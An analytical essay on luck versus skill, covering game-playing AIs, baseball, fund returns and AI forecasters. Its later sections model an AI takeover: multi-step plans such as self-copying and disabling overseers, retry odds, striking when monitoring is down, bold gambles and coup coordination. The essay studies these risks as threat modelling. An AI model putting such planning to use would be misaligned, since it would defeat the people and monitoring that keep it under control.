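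Libratus won by aiming for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. It did not predict the cards, and it mostly did not try to exploit its opponents' habits. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided neither seat has an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each shape at random a third of the time. That strategy only breaks even, but in poker an equilibrium strategy profits from the opponent's mistakes. Libratus could only approximate the equilibrium because the game is far too large to solve exactly.

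The guarantee doesn't extend to games with more players. In Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), their next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker against five professionals at a time, drawn from 13 who had each won more than $1 million at the game. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths (p = 0.028). In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths per hand (p = 0.014). The evidence from each experiment is much weaker than the evidence for Libratus, but luck is unlikely to explain both results.

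Pluribus needed fewer hands because Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from the score. Suppose that before the last card, the AI has a one in four chance of winning a pot of 40 chips, so its position is worth 10. If the right card comes, AIVAT subtracts 30 from the AI's score, and if it doesn't, AIVAT adds 10. The corrections average out to zero:

(1/4 × −30) + (3/4 × 10) = 0.

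AIVAT's corrections for luck favour neither side, even when the estimated values are inaccurate, though inaccurate estimates remove less luck. AIVAT also accounts for the other hands the AI might have held, since opponents who couldn't see its cards would have acted the same way.

*AIVAT* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that it cut the standard deviation to a third, so about a tenth as much data was enough. A version described in *PokerSkill* makes 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000. Without such methods, tests against people are slow and expensive. In the Libratus match, four professionals played from morning to evening for 20 days, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

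Using AIVAT requires knowing how likely a player is to choose each action, so Brown and Sandholm could apply it to Pluribus but not to the human professionals. They couldn't tell from 10,000 hands which professionals had played well and which had been lucky.

Variance reduction makes it easier to tell which player is better, but it doesn't make the better player more likely to win. A player who loses all their chips to an unlucky card doesn't get them back if AIVAT later shows that they played the hand well. An AI whose sound plan failed through bad luck would also be left with the loss.

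### Hidden information after poker

AI took longer to master Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can't see an enemy piece's rank until one of their own pieces fights it. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the level of a human expert in 2022 and won 84% of its games against expert players, according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plays much better than the best people and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

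The program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who was ranked first for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, lost one and drew four, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Ataraxos used the same strategy in every game, so Niemeijer could look for its weaknesses as the match went on. Max Roelofs, a three-time world championship runner-up, said that margins between top players are normally very thin because the game forces them to take risks.

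The researchers attribute Ataraxos's one defeat in the Stratego match to luck rather than a flaw in the program, according to the Japanese article *見えない駒を読むAIが、Strategoの最強人類を崩した* (technews, 2026). Players have to vary how they arrange their pieces so that opponents can't learn where to find them, and sometimes an arrangement happens to fare badly against the opponent's. Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against people who challenged it at the 2025 world championship.

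The Stratego program Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, counting a draw as half a win. The poker program Libratus would have needed about 10,000 hands for an 85% chance of finishing ahead. A game of Stratego can last up to 2,000 moves, so a good deal of luck can even out before anyone wins, whereas a poker hand ends after a few decisions.

A contest can involve a lot of luck even if its rules contain almost none. In the online game *Generals.io*, two players command armies on a grid and see only the squares next to their own territory. Both move simultaneously every half-second, so neither can win by making more moves. The only random elements in the rules are the map and the starting positions. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an AI that came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public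 server. Against the two strongest human players, it won 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The best player in the world therefore lost about a quarter of its games against one person and about a third against another. Some of those defeats may have come from real weaknesses, but hidden information alone can cause others. A player who can't see the enemy army has to guess where it is, and even the best guess is sometimes wrong. In the skill-plus-noise model, the results correspond to these gaps in skill.

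| Match | AI's score | Skill gap, in standard deviations of one side's noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 85% | 1.5 |
| *Generals.io*, first opponent | 74% | 0.9 |
| *Generals.io*, second opponent | 64% | 0.5 |

The figures are rough, particularly for the two shorter matches. They measure the gap against the luck in each game, so they don't show that one AI is more intelligent than another. A player on the *Generals.io* server can lose one game in four and still top the rankings, because each game starts from a fresh map. At the same odds, an AI with only one chance to seize power would face a one in four risk of losing everything.

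## The paradox of skill

The size of the skill gap depends partly on who gets to compete. In most established contests, the weakest candidates never get in and the rest copy what works, so the gaps between competitors shrink. Luck then accounts for more of the difference in results, even if everyone is better than before. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin, who wrote *The Success Equation* (2012), calls this the paradox of skill. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he credits the idea to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who used it in *Full House* (1996) to explain a puzzle about baseball.

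If greater skill makes results more random, contests between people and a very capable AI could be decided mostly by luck, which would give people some protection. Whether that happens depends on why the gaps in skill shrink.

### Splitting results into skill and luck

Suppose that each competitor's result is skill plus luck, and that the two are independent. Their variances then add up:

variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck.

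The variance of skill measures how much competitors differ from each other, not how good they are. If the standard deviation is 2 for skill and 1 for luck, the variance of results is 4 + 1 = 5, and luck accounts for a fifth of it. If the standard deviation of skill halves while luck stays the same, the variance of results is 1 + 1 = 2, and luck accounts for half. The last column of the table uses the skill-plus-noise model to show the effect on two competitors whose skills are one standard deviation apart.

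| Standard deviation of skill | Luck's share of the variance | Better competitor wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% |

The calculation doesn't include the average level of skill, so if everyone improves by ten units, luck's share stays the same. If better training mostly helps the best competitors, and the spread of skill doubles from 2 to 4, luck's share falls from 20% to about 6%. Mauboussin's summary that "as skill improves, luck becomes more important" is therefore true only when improvement also narrows the spread of skill.

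Repeating a contest makes it possible to estimate the split between skill and luck, but only if skill stays constant and one season's luck doesn't carry over into the next. The correlation between competitors' results in two seasons then equals skill's share of the variance. For the three rows of the table, the correlation would be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

### The last .400 hitter

A baseball player's batting average is hits divided by official attempts, or at-bats. In 1941 Ted Williams averaged .406, and nobody in the major leagues has reached .400 over a full season since. Between 1901 and 1930, at least one hitter had reached .400 in nine of the thirty seasons.

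The typical player did not get worse at hitting. *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball* (Miceli, 2005) gives the same league batting average, .259, for 1876–1890 and for the 1980s. The first period had twelve .400 seasons and the second had none.

In *Losing the Edge*, a 1983 magazine article, Gould suggested that the spread of batting averages had narrowed. If so, both the best and the worst hitters should have moved towards the average. He compared each year's league average with the five highest and five lowest averages among regular players. The top five were 91 points (thousandths) above the league average in the nineteenth century, 81 from 1901 to 1930, and 69 over the next five decades. The gap between the bottom five and the league average fell from 71 points to the mid-40s early in the twentieth century and the mid-30s later, although it grew again in the 1970s. FanGraphs' *Toppling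 Ted* also finds that the standard deviation of batting averages has shrunk over time.

Part of the early spread was luck. A player with a 26% chance of a hit at each attempt has an average that varies, over n at-bats, with a standard deviation of

√(0.26 × 0.74 / n).

That is about 20 points over 500 at-bats and 36 points over 150, roughly the minimum number of at-bats Gould accepted for the short seasons of the 1870s. He cautions readers about the nineteenth-century figures for this reason.

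The same formula gives a rough estimate of how luck's share has changed. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012), a hitter four standard deviations above average, as Williams was, would have hit .380 in 2011. If the average player hit .260 in both years, the standard deviation fell from about 36 points to 30. With luck's standard deviation at 20 points, luck's share of the variance rose from about 30% to a little over 40%.

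Miceli attributes the narrowing to better screening. He assumes that a player's batting average depends on his ability relative to the league's, since the player bats against the league's pitchers. If abilities are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the average is 75 and the best player is 1.33 times as good as the average. If scouts learn to reject everyone below 80, the average rises to 90 and the best player is only 1.11 times as good, though his own ability has not changed. Gould puts more weight on shared methods, such as fielders learning where to stand and teams keeping detailed records of each hitter's weaknesses.

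Players and coaches tend to give a simpler explanation, that pitchers have improved. Michigan Public (2025) reports that only eight players were averaging .300 late in the 2025 season, compared with 55 in 1999, and that the league average had fallen to .246. Better pitching probably explains much of this recent fall. It explains the end of .400 hitting less well, because the league average was about the same before and after. However, the league average partly depends on the rules. After hitting collapsed in 1968, officials lowered the pitcher's mound and shrank the strike zone to help batters.

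Other changes may have affected the best hitters in particular. After about 1920, many players tried for home runs instead of frequent hits, and teams began to bring in fresh pitchers late in the game. Gould accepts that such changes mattered. His theory also failed one test. The leagues grew from 16 teams to 24 in the 1960s, which let in weaker players and should have moved both the best and worst hitters further from the average, but only the worst hitters moved further away.

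Batting averages can't show directly whether players improved, since hitters and pitchers may have improved together. *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling* (Yan, Burgos and colleagues, 2022) estimates a player's talent from how far he stood out and how many people were competing for places in the league. Ty Cobb had a higher average in 1911 than Tony Gwynn had in 1997, but Gwynn gets the higher talent score because he came from a larger pool. The ranking depends on the paper's estimate of the pool's size.

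Races against the clock avoid this problem. Between 1932 and 2008, the winning time in the men's Olympic marathon fell by about 25 minutes, and the gap between first and twentieth place fell from 40 minutes to 9, according to figures from Mauboussin's book reported in Advisor Perspectives. The twentieth-place time therefore fell by about 56 minutes, which is clear evidence that a field can improve and converge at the same time.

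### Funds that beat the market

Professional investors also compete against skilled rivals who have much the same information. In the first half of 2026, 67% of actively managed funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index, according to *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* by Ganti, Flaherty and Didio. In 2025 the figure was 79%.

We can infer little about luck from these figures. If passive investors earn the market's return, active investors as a group must earn it too before costs, because one can beat the market only at another's expense. After costs, the group must trail the market, however skilled its members are. But fees may not be the only reason so many funds trail the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* found similar long-run results for share funds whether or not fees were deducted. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard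 Year-End 2024*, Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski point to the strong performance of the largest companies, which hurts any fund that holds less of them than the index does.

Better evidence comes from how often successful funds repeat their success. The table combines the 2024 scorecard with figures from *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues.

| Large-company funds | Stayed in that group every year | Expected from luck alone |
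|---|---|---|
| Top half in 2021, followed for four more years | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| Top quarter in 2022, followed for two more years | 0% | 6.25% |
| Top quarter in 2023, followed for two more years | 29% | 6.25% |
| Top half in 2023, followed for two more years | 49% | 25% |

Ganti and colleagues treat the first result as evidence that success tends to come from luck. But the last two rows show far more repetition than luck would produce, and managers are unlikely to have suddenly become skilled in 2023. Investment style is a better explanation, because funds that favour the same kind of company do well or badly together for years, until the market turns. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, while only 6% of the earlier top quarter stayed there. If each period's luck were independent, both groups would have had about the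 same chance of finishing in the top quarter.

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried to remove the effect of style. They compared each of 3,156 American funds with a passive mix of investments that had the same exposure to the whole market, to small companies and to cheap shares. A fund's alpha is its average return minus that of the passive mix. To find out what luck alone would produce, they subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns, so that no fund had a true advantage. They then built 10,000 artificial histories by drawing months at random from 1984 to 2006, and divided each alpha by its standard error.

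At the 95th percentile, luck alone produced a score of 1.68, while the real funds scored 1.54 after fees and 2.04 before fees. At the 5th percentile, luck produced −1.71 and the real funds scored −2.19 before fees. Some managers are therefore better than luck can explain and others are worse, but few are good enough to cover their costs. Fama and French estimate that true alpha before fees has a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year.

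The spread in skill is small compared with the spread in luck. Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, cites research that attributes about 92% of the differences between funds' results to noise. If the remaining 8% is skill with a standard deviation of 1.25% a year, luck has a standard deviation of about 4.2% a year. By the square-root rule, a manager who adds 1.25% a year would need about 45 years for the total gain to reach two standard deviations of luck, and few careers last that long. This is only a rough guide, because the 92% and 1.25% figures come from different studies.

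Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, argue that Fama and French's test misses some skilled funds. A fund with 24 months of real data may appear in only 12 months of one of the test's artificial histories. This makes extreme scores more common in those histories, so the test holds real funds to too high a standard. An earlier method found skill where there was none. Harvey and Liu's corrected test gives results between the two.

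All this shows that luck is important in investing, but the paradox also implies that it has become more important. Fama and French provide some evidence for this, having found stronger signs of skill in 1975–2002 than in 1984–2006. They suggest that skilled managers may have lost their edge as the industry grew, but also that the best may have left for hedge funds, or that the older data may be less reliable.

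Fund managers can also be skilled without their results showing it. In a model by the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, investors put money into a successful fund until it is too large to beat the market. Fama and French reject the model's prediction that funds earn just enough to cover their costs, since most earn less. But they find less outperformance among funds with over $1 billion, as one would expect if size makes it harder to beat the market.

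### An entrant from outside the range

Baseball players and fund managers converged in skill because they went through similar selection and learned from one another. An AI would not have gone through the same process, so the narrow range of human skill doesn't limit how much better or worse the AI could be.

In an example of the model with 100 people, skill has a standard deviation of 0.5 and luck has a standard deviation of 1. Luck then accounts for 80% of the variance in their results, and the most skilled person finishes first only about one time in ten. An AI whose skill is five units above the human average, and whose luck varies as much as theirs, beats all 100 people about 97% of the time. With the same luck, an AI only one unit above the average finishes first about 5% of the time.

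The sceptic could reply that the competitors converged because they are close to a limit that would stop an AI too. Gould writes in *Full House* that the average player has moved "closer to the right wall", his term for the upper limit of human performance (quoted in Star Tribune, 1996). But a limit on human performance need not apply to machines. Top chess players are also close in ability, and programs play far better than all of them. The reply works only if there is little room to improve on human performance, as in predicting a pinball's path past its twelfth bounce, and convergence among people is not evidence of that.

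FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, told Astral Codex Ten that its AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. Fama and French estimate that only about 2.3% of fund managers add more than 2.5% a year before fees. By that estimate, a lasting 25% advantage would be 20 standard deviations above the human average. Scott Alexander believes the company but accepts that the result could be luck. Luck can raise the returns of a portfolio with a few large bets much more than those of an ordinary fund.

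### When AI systems compete with each other

The paradox applies more directly to rival AI systems, because they can converge quickly. Commercial AI forecasters usually combine a leading general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, with software that guides its research. Metaculus estimated that this software was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. A company without it could therefore match today's best systems in about nine months by switching to newer models, though it would still be behind if its rivals had improved too. Some people in the field think the software is now worth more.

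The leading systems were already close to one another in July 2026, when several of them matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. When Alexander asked FutureSearch and its rival Preseen how likely a US-China treaty to slow down AI was, they answered 1% and 2.2%. Similar answers don't prove equal skill, but they make it harder for one system to do much better than the other.

If the leaders are nearly equal, they should often change places. Two people and two bots from the top ten of the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup were in the top ten again partway through the summer contest. A bot from Preseen fell from third place to fortieth. Around the same time, Preseen won a separate Metaculus contest on financial questions, ahead of every human entrant.

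Luck was not the only factor. If 100 equally skilled forecasters had entered both Cups, on average one of the spring top ten would have made the summer top ten by chance, and four or more would have done so less than 1% of the time. With 40 entrants, four or more would have done so about 20% of the time, so the strength of this evidence depends on the size of the field. The summer standings were also incomplete, so luck affected them more than it would have affected the final standings.

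If several AI systems were about equally capable of seizing power, luck could therefore decide which of them led at the critical moment. People could not rely on the safest system to win, even if it was slightly more capable than its rivals. A developer's lead over close rivals would also be weak evidence that its methods were better.

The systems may not stay close in skill. Gould compared baseball with the history of life, in which a new body plan first appears in many varieties and only a few survive. Echinoderms, the group that includes starfish, began with more than 20 basic forms and now have five. AI is a young technology, and a developer that finds a much better training method could quickly move ahead. Mauboussin advises people in very competitive fields to look for unusual tactics or areas where skill still varies widely. AI developers have the same incentive, and one that succeeds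 would widen the spread of skill again.

### When people share the same tools

AI tools could also narrow the differences in skill between people. Suppose skill varies across a group of analysts with a standard deviation of 2, and luck, which is independent for each analyst, has a standard deviation of 1. If they all start using the same AI forecaster and their own judgement then makes only a quarter as much difference, the standard deviation of skill falls to 0.5 and luck's share of the variance rises from 20% to 80%. All of them may forecast better than before, but the best analyst will beat the others much less reliably.

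This assumes that the tool leaves private luck unchanged. If it also removes each analyst's small random mistakes, and private luck falls to 0.25, luck's share is still 20%. The tool's own errors would affect everyone in the same way, so they would hardly change the ranking. But they could be disastrous for the group, for example if every analyst missed the same warning about an AI system.

Sharing a tool makes the analysts more equal to each other, but not necessarily to an opposing AI. If that AI is far more capable than their shared tool, they will all be behind it by about the same amount.

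## Whether chance favours the defender or the challenger

The skill-plus-noise model treats both sides of a contest alike, but the sides in a takeover start from different positions. People already run the world, so they are the defenders, and an AI trying to take over would be a challenger that wins only if it changes that. Sceptics can argue that bad luck therefore hurts mainly the challenger.

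### When every step must succeed

Suppose a takeover plan has ten steps, such as copying itself to outside computers, raising money and disabling the people who could switch it off. Each step has a 90% chance of success, the chances are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The plan then succeeds with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If each step of a takeover has an independent 90% chance of success, an AI has a 12% chance of completing twenty steps. To have a 90% chance of completing even ten, it would need to succeed at each one about 99% of the time. The defenders need only one step to fail, and they don't have to know in advance which one. The AI may also get no second attempt, because people who discover a failed takeover are still in control and can switch it off.

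Few plans are this brittle. If the AI can try each step once more after a failure, its chance of passing a step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the plan rises from 35% to 90%. It may also be able to replace a step, for example by borrowing money it failed to earn. Retries help less if failures attract attention. If half of all failures expose the plan and end it, and the AI can otherwise keep trying, it passes each step with probability

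0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 95%

and completes all ten 58% of the time.

The steps are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the defenders are careless, in which case each step succeeds 99% of the time. If they are alert instead, each step succeeds 54% of the time. A step still has a 90% chance on average, but the whole plan now succeeds about 72% of the time, because defenders who miss the first step will probably miss the rest. Shared causes therefore help a plan in which every step must succeed, although they hurt an actor that needs only one of many attempts to succeed. Early successes can also lower the plan's chances if they alarm people and make the later steps harder.

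Stopping an AI takes several steps too. Someone has to notice a warning, understand it, persuade the people in charge and carry out a response. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. At Knight Capital, for example, nobody acted on the warning emails.

### How often coups succeed

Coups offer some evidence about plans like this, because a small group plots in secret against a government that usually commands far more force. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's leader. It classes an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

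Powell and Thyne have maintained the dataset since. *Coups and regimes*, a dissertation, gives the totals as of October 2024, and Index on Censorship reports the researchers' figures for Africa from 2021 to 2023. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, keeps a separate, larger list.

| Period | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2010, worldwide (Powell and Thyne) | 457 | 49.7% |
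| 2003–2010, worldwide (Powell and Thyne) | 18 | 67% |
| 1950–2024, worldwide (*Coups and regimes*) | 491 | 49.9% |
| 2021–2023, Africa (Index on Censorship) | 13 | 62% |
| 1945–early 2026, worldwide (Cline Center) | 880 | 54% |

DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports that soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to do so in Benin, all within eight weeks in late 2025. Another coup attempt failed in Niger on 29 August 2026. Powell has added it to the dataset and expects to revise the dataset substantially soon, so the totals may change.

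A plan with ten independent steps would need a 93% chance at each step to succeed half the time. Coup plotters may be that good, or their plans may have fewer steps, but they also choose when to act. *Coups and regimes* reports 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, a rate of only about 4%. Since failure can mean prison, exile or death, plotters are unlikely to act without some assurance of success. The rates in the table therefore describe only the attempts that somebody thought worth the risk.

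Counting abandoned or foiled plots would lower the success rates for coups. The Cline Center lists 281 conspiracies in addition to the 880 attempts, and treating these as failures lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. Powell and Thyne leave plots out because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. Plots that nobody discovered are missing from both lists.

About half of coup attempts succeed, but that doesn't mean each attempt has an even chance. All 13 attempts in Venezuela failed, which would happen only about once in 8,000 times if the odds were even each time. In Syria, 8 of 12 succeeded.

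### Why officers join a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh tries to explain why some coups succeed, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data he compiled on 471 attempts. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with seeing a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins.

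Imagine 100 officers who will each join a coup if they expect at least half of the others to join. The coup succeeds if they all expect it to succeed and fails if they all expect it to fail, even though their weapons and political opinions are the same in both cases. This is why plotters try to seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won.

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They had much more force than the resistance led by Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the coup was collapsing, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's (2017) review of Singh's book. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey them and called off an attack on the parliament.

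Singh also finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, because generals can more easily persuade others that the outcome is settled. The failed coup in Niger fits this pattern. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that junior officers and frontline soldiers allegedly took part.

Expectations alone do not decide whether a coup succeeds, however. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over television stations, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the flow of information until loyal officers arrested them. Orbach adds that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that Singh underrates ideology. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers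 sympathised with a revolt until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered them to crush it.

If Singh is mostly right, a challenger's starting resources matter less in a coup than Tullock's formula implies, because most of its eventual strength comes from people who join later. A rumour or a missed phone call in the first few hours can decide which side those people join. Nobody can forecast such accidents, but a weak challenger can still benefit from them.

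### From a coup to an AI takeover

An AI working inside a company or government would resemble a coup plotter in some ways. It would start with access the defenders had given it, it would have to hide its intentions, and it might try to take over existing institutions instead of fighting them.

A coup counts as successful if it lasts a week in one country, whereas an AI takeover would need a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world. Foreign opposition can defeat even an ordinary coup. The attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, according to Africa Defense Forum. A challenger that wins must also then defend its position. General Tchiani, who took power in Niger in a 2023 coup, was the target of the attempt in 2026.

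Officers can join a coup because the new rulers will still need an army. People would have much less reason to join an AI if they expected it to eliminate them, although they might not know its plans. An AI could look for support among other AI systems. Copies of the same model might predict each other's actions more easily than officers can, but people who caught one copy would have reason to suspect them all.

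The coup data are therefore good evidence that small groups can often overthrow stronger defenders when they choose the moment, but they provide little evidence of how often an AI would succeed.

### A better newcomer lost by chance

Chance can also defeat a challenger that nobody is trying to stop. In 1958 the statistician Patrick Moran described a model of a population of constant size. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces one that dies. Every individual is equally likely to die. A mutant with fitness r is r times as likely to reproduce as an ordinary individual.

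Suppose a single mutant appears with a 10% advantage, so r = 1.1. Its descendants reproduce faster, so they would always take over if chance played no part, but they may die out by chance while there are only a few of them. Whenever the number of mutants changes, it is r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so it rises with probability r/(1 + r) and falls with probability 1/(1 + r).

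Let q be the probability that one mutant's line eventually dies out in a very large population. This happens if the first change is a fall. It also happens if the first change is a rise and the number of mutants later drops from two to one and from one to zero, each with probability q. So

q = 1/(1 + r) + (r/(1 + r)) × q².

The solution below 1 is q = 1/r. The mutant's line takes over with probability

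1 − 1/r = 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 9%.

The better type is therefore lost ten times out of eleven. Its advantage still matters a great deal, since a newcomer with no advantage would take over a population of 1,000 only once in 1,000 times. The better type does better still when luck plays a smaller part. In another standard model, where the number of offspring varies about half as much, the same 10% advantage leads to a takeover about 18% of the time.

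New mutants may keep arriving. If each one starts alone and its fate is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of k mutants takes over is 1 − (1/1.1)ᵏ.

| Mutants that arrive | Chance that at least one takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 25 | 91% |
| 50 | 99% |

It takes eleven arrivals, on average, for a newcomer to succeed. Chance protects the existing population well against any one newcomer but very little against a long series of them.

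AI developers release new models several times a year, so people could also face a series of challengers. In Moran's model, a failed mutant leaves the population no better at resisting the next one, whereas people who catch an AI attempting a takeover can close the route it used. But later AI systems will probably be more capable, and people who escaped by luck without noticing the attempt would have learned nothing from it.

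### Lucky once or lucky always

Every step of an attempt may have to succeed, which favours the defender, but a challenger who can keep trying needs only one attempt to work. After its bomb failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, in 1984, the Irish Republican Army said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. If a ten-step plan succeeds 35% of the time and failures do the challenger no lasting harm, three independent attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success. If the first failure rules out another attempt, the chance stays at 35%.

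Guinea-Bissau's president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, faced his third known coup attempt in October 2025, after others in 2022 and 2023, according to International IDEA (2025). He survived all three, but the military removed him before the end of the year. The earlier plotters may have suffered severely for their failure, but that did not deter the next ones.

A challenger can also choose when to attack. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success on nine days out of ten and a 55% chance on the tenth, because staff are away or a monitoring system is down. An attack on a random day succeeds 10% of the time. A challenger that can recognise the weak day and wait for it succeeds 55% of the time. It doesn't have to predict when that day will come, so a short forecast horizon hardly hurts it. The defenders would do better if their defences were equally strong every day, even if the average strength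 were no higher.

### Bold play

In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage asked how a gambler should bet to reach a target when the odds are unfavourable. If every bet pays even money, the best method is bold play, which means staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

Suppose a gambler has $100 and needs $200. The table shows the chance of reaching $200 before running out of money for a gambler who wins 40% of bets and for one who wins 60%.

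| Stake per bet | Wins 40% of bets | Wins 60% of bets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 40% | 60% |
| $50 | 31% | 69% |
| $10 | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| $1 | practically zero | practically certain |

The weaker gambler has to avoid making many small bets, because the more bets there are, the more likely the stronger side is to come out ahead. Similarly, in sport, a player who wins 40% of points has a 40% chance of winning a one-point match, a 27% chance of winning a best-of-nine and only about a 2% chance of winning a best-of-99.

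The weaker side can gain by choosing a plan that is worse on average, if the plan is risky enough. In the skill-plus-noise model, a side that trails by one unit wins 8% of the time when the noise on each side has a standard deviation of 0.5. If it switches to a gamble that lowers its average result by another half unit but raises the standard deviation of its own noise to 3, its chance of winning rises to 31%.

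An AI that is weaker than the people opposing it might therefore prefer one sudden, confusing attempt to a long campaign. A stronger AI would have reason to build up many small, safe gains instead, as Virtu does. People who were steadily losing to an AI might also want to gamble, for example by shutting down the networks it runs on, even though this would do them great harm.

Bold play is best only for someone who cares about nothing except reaching the target. The weaker gambler who stakes $100 loses $20 on average, so a person who would be content with the $100 should keep it. An AI that could achieve much of what it wants under human control might likewise decline a gamble that could get it shut down. Leaders of countries may reason this way too. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that easier attacks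 on land might make the results of war more variable, and so deter cautious leaders from starting one.

### Whom noise helps

These cases suggest that noise helps whichever side would lose without it. In Moran's model, the fitter newcomer would always win without luck, so luck protects the existing population. In the Soviet coup, confusion helped Yeltsin's side, which was weaker and was defending the existing president. When a few officers overthrow a government, confusion also helps the weaker side, which in this case is the challenger.

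How much noise helps depends on the kind of contest. For example, a strong challenger might pass every step without noise but pass each step only 90% of the time with it. A weak challenger might fail every step without noise but pass each step 10% of the time with it. All the chances are independent.

| Contest | Strong challenger wins | Weak challenger wins |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one try | 90% | 10% |
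| Ten steps that must all succeed | 35% | one in ten billion |
| Ten tries, one success is enough | almost always | 65% |

A plan with ten necessary steps suits the defender best, because noise removes most of the strong challenger's chance of success and adds almost nothing to the weak one's. When the challenger has ten tries at a single step, noise barely affects the strong challenger but gives the weak one a better than even chance.

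The sceptic's hope that chance will protect people is therefore most reasonable when a capable AI depends on a long, fragile plan that it can try only once. If the AI is weak but can keep trying, people would be safer in a more predictable world.

### When both sides invest more

A challenger can choose where to attack as well as when. Garfinkel and Dafoe study how much this choice helps as attacker and defender both invest more. They ask how that investment changes the offence-defence balance, which is the relative ease of attacking and defending.

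The first example is an invasion across a border with ten possible points of attack. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates its force on a few points, but each point has room for at most one unit. Defending is easier than attacking, so the attacker loses two units for every unit of defenders it has to overcome.

If both sides have two units, the defender has 0.2 of a unit at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets a total of 1.2 units through. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

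| Force on each side | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row. Growth helps the attacker at first, because the attacker can send more force through gaps in the defence. Later it helps the defender, who can eventually hold every point strongly enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the importance of gaps with the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies used false information to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites.

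The same pattern appears in their model of software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can then use, on average,

A × (100 − D) / 100

flaws. If each side finds 10, nine are usable. If each finds 50, the figure is 25, and if each finds 90, it is nine again. Better AI tools for finding flaws could therefore help attackers first and defenders later. But if one flaw is enough for an attack, the defence has to be almost complete. The average number of usable flaws falls below one only when each side finds 99 of the 100.

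In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits, because it repairs the ones the attacker would have used. Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so they may also find many of the same flaws. On the other hand, no new flaws appear in the model over time, whereas real programmers, human or AI, keep writing new code that can contain them.

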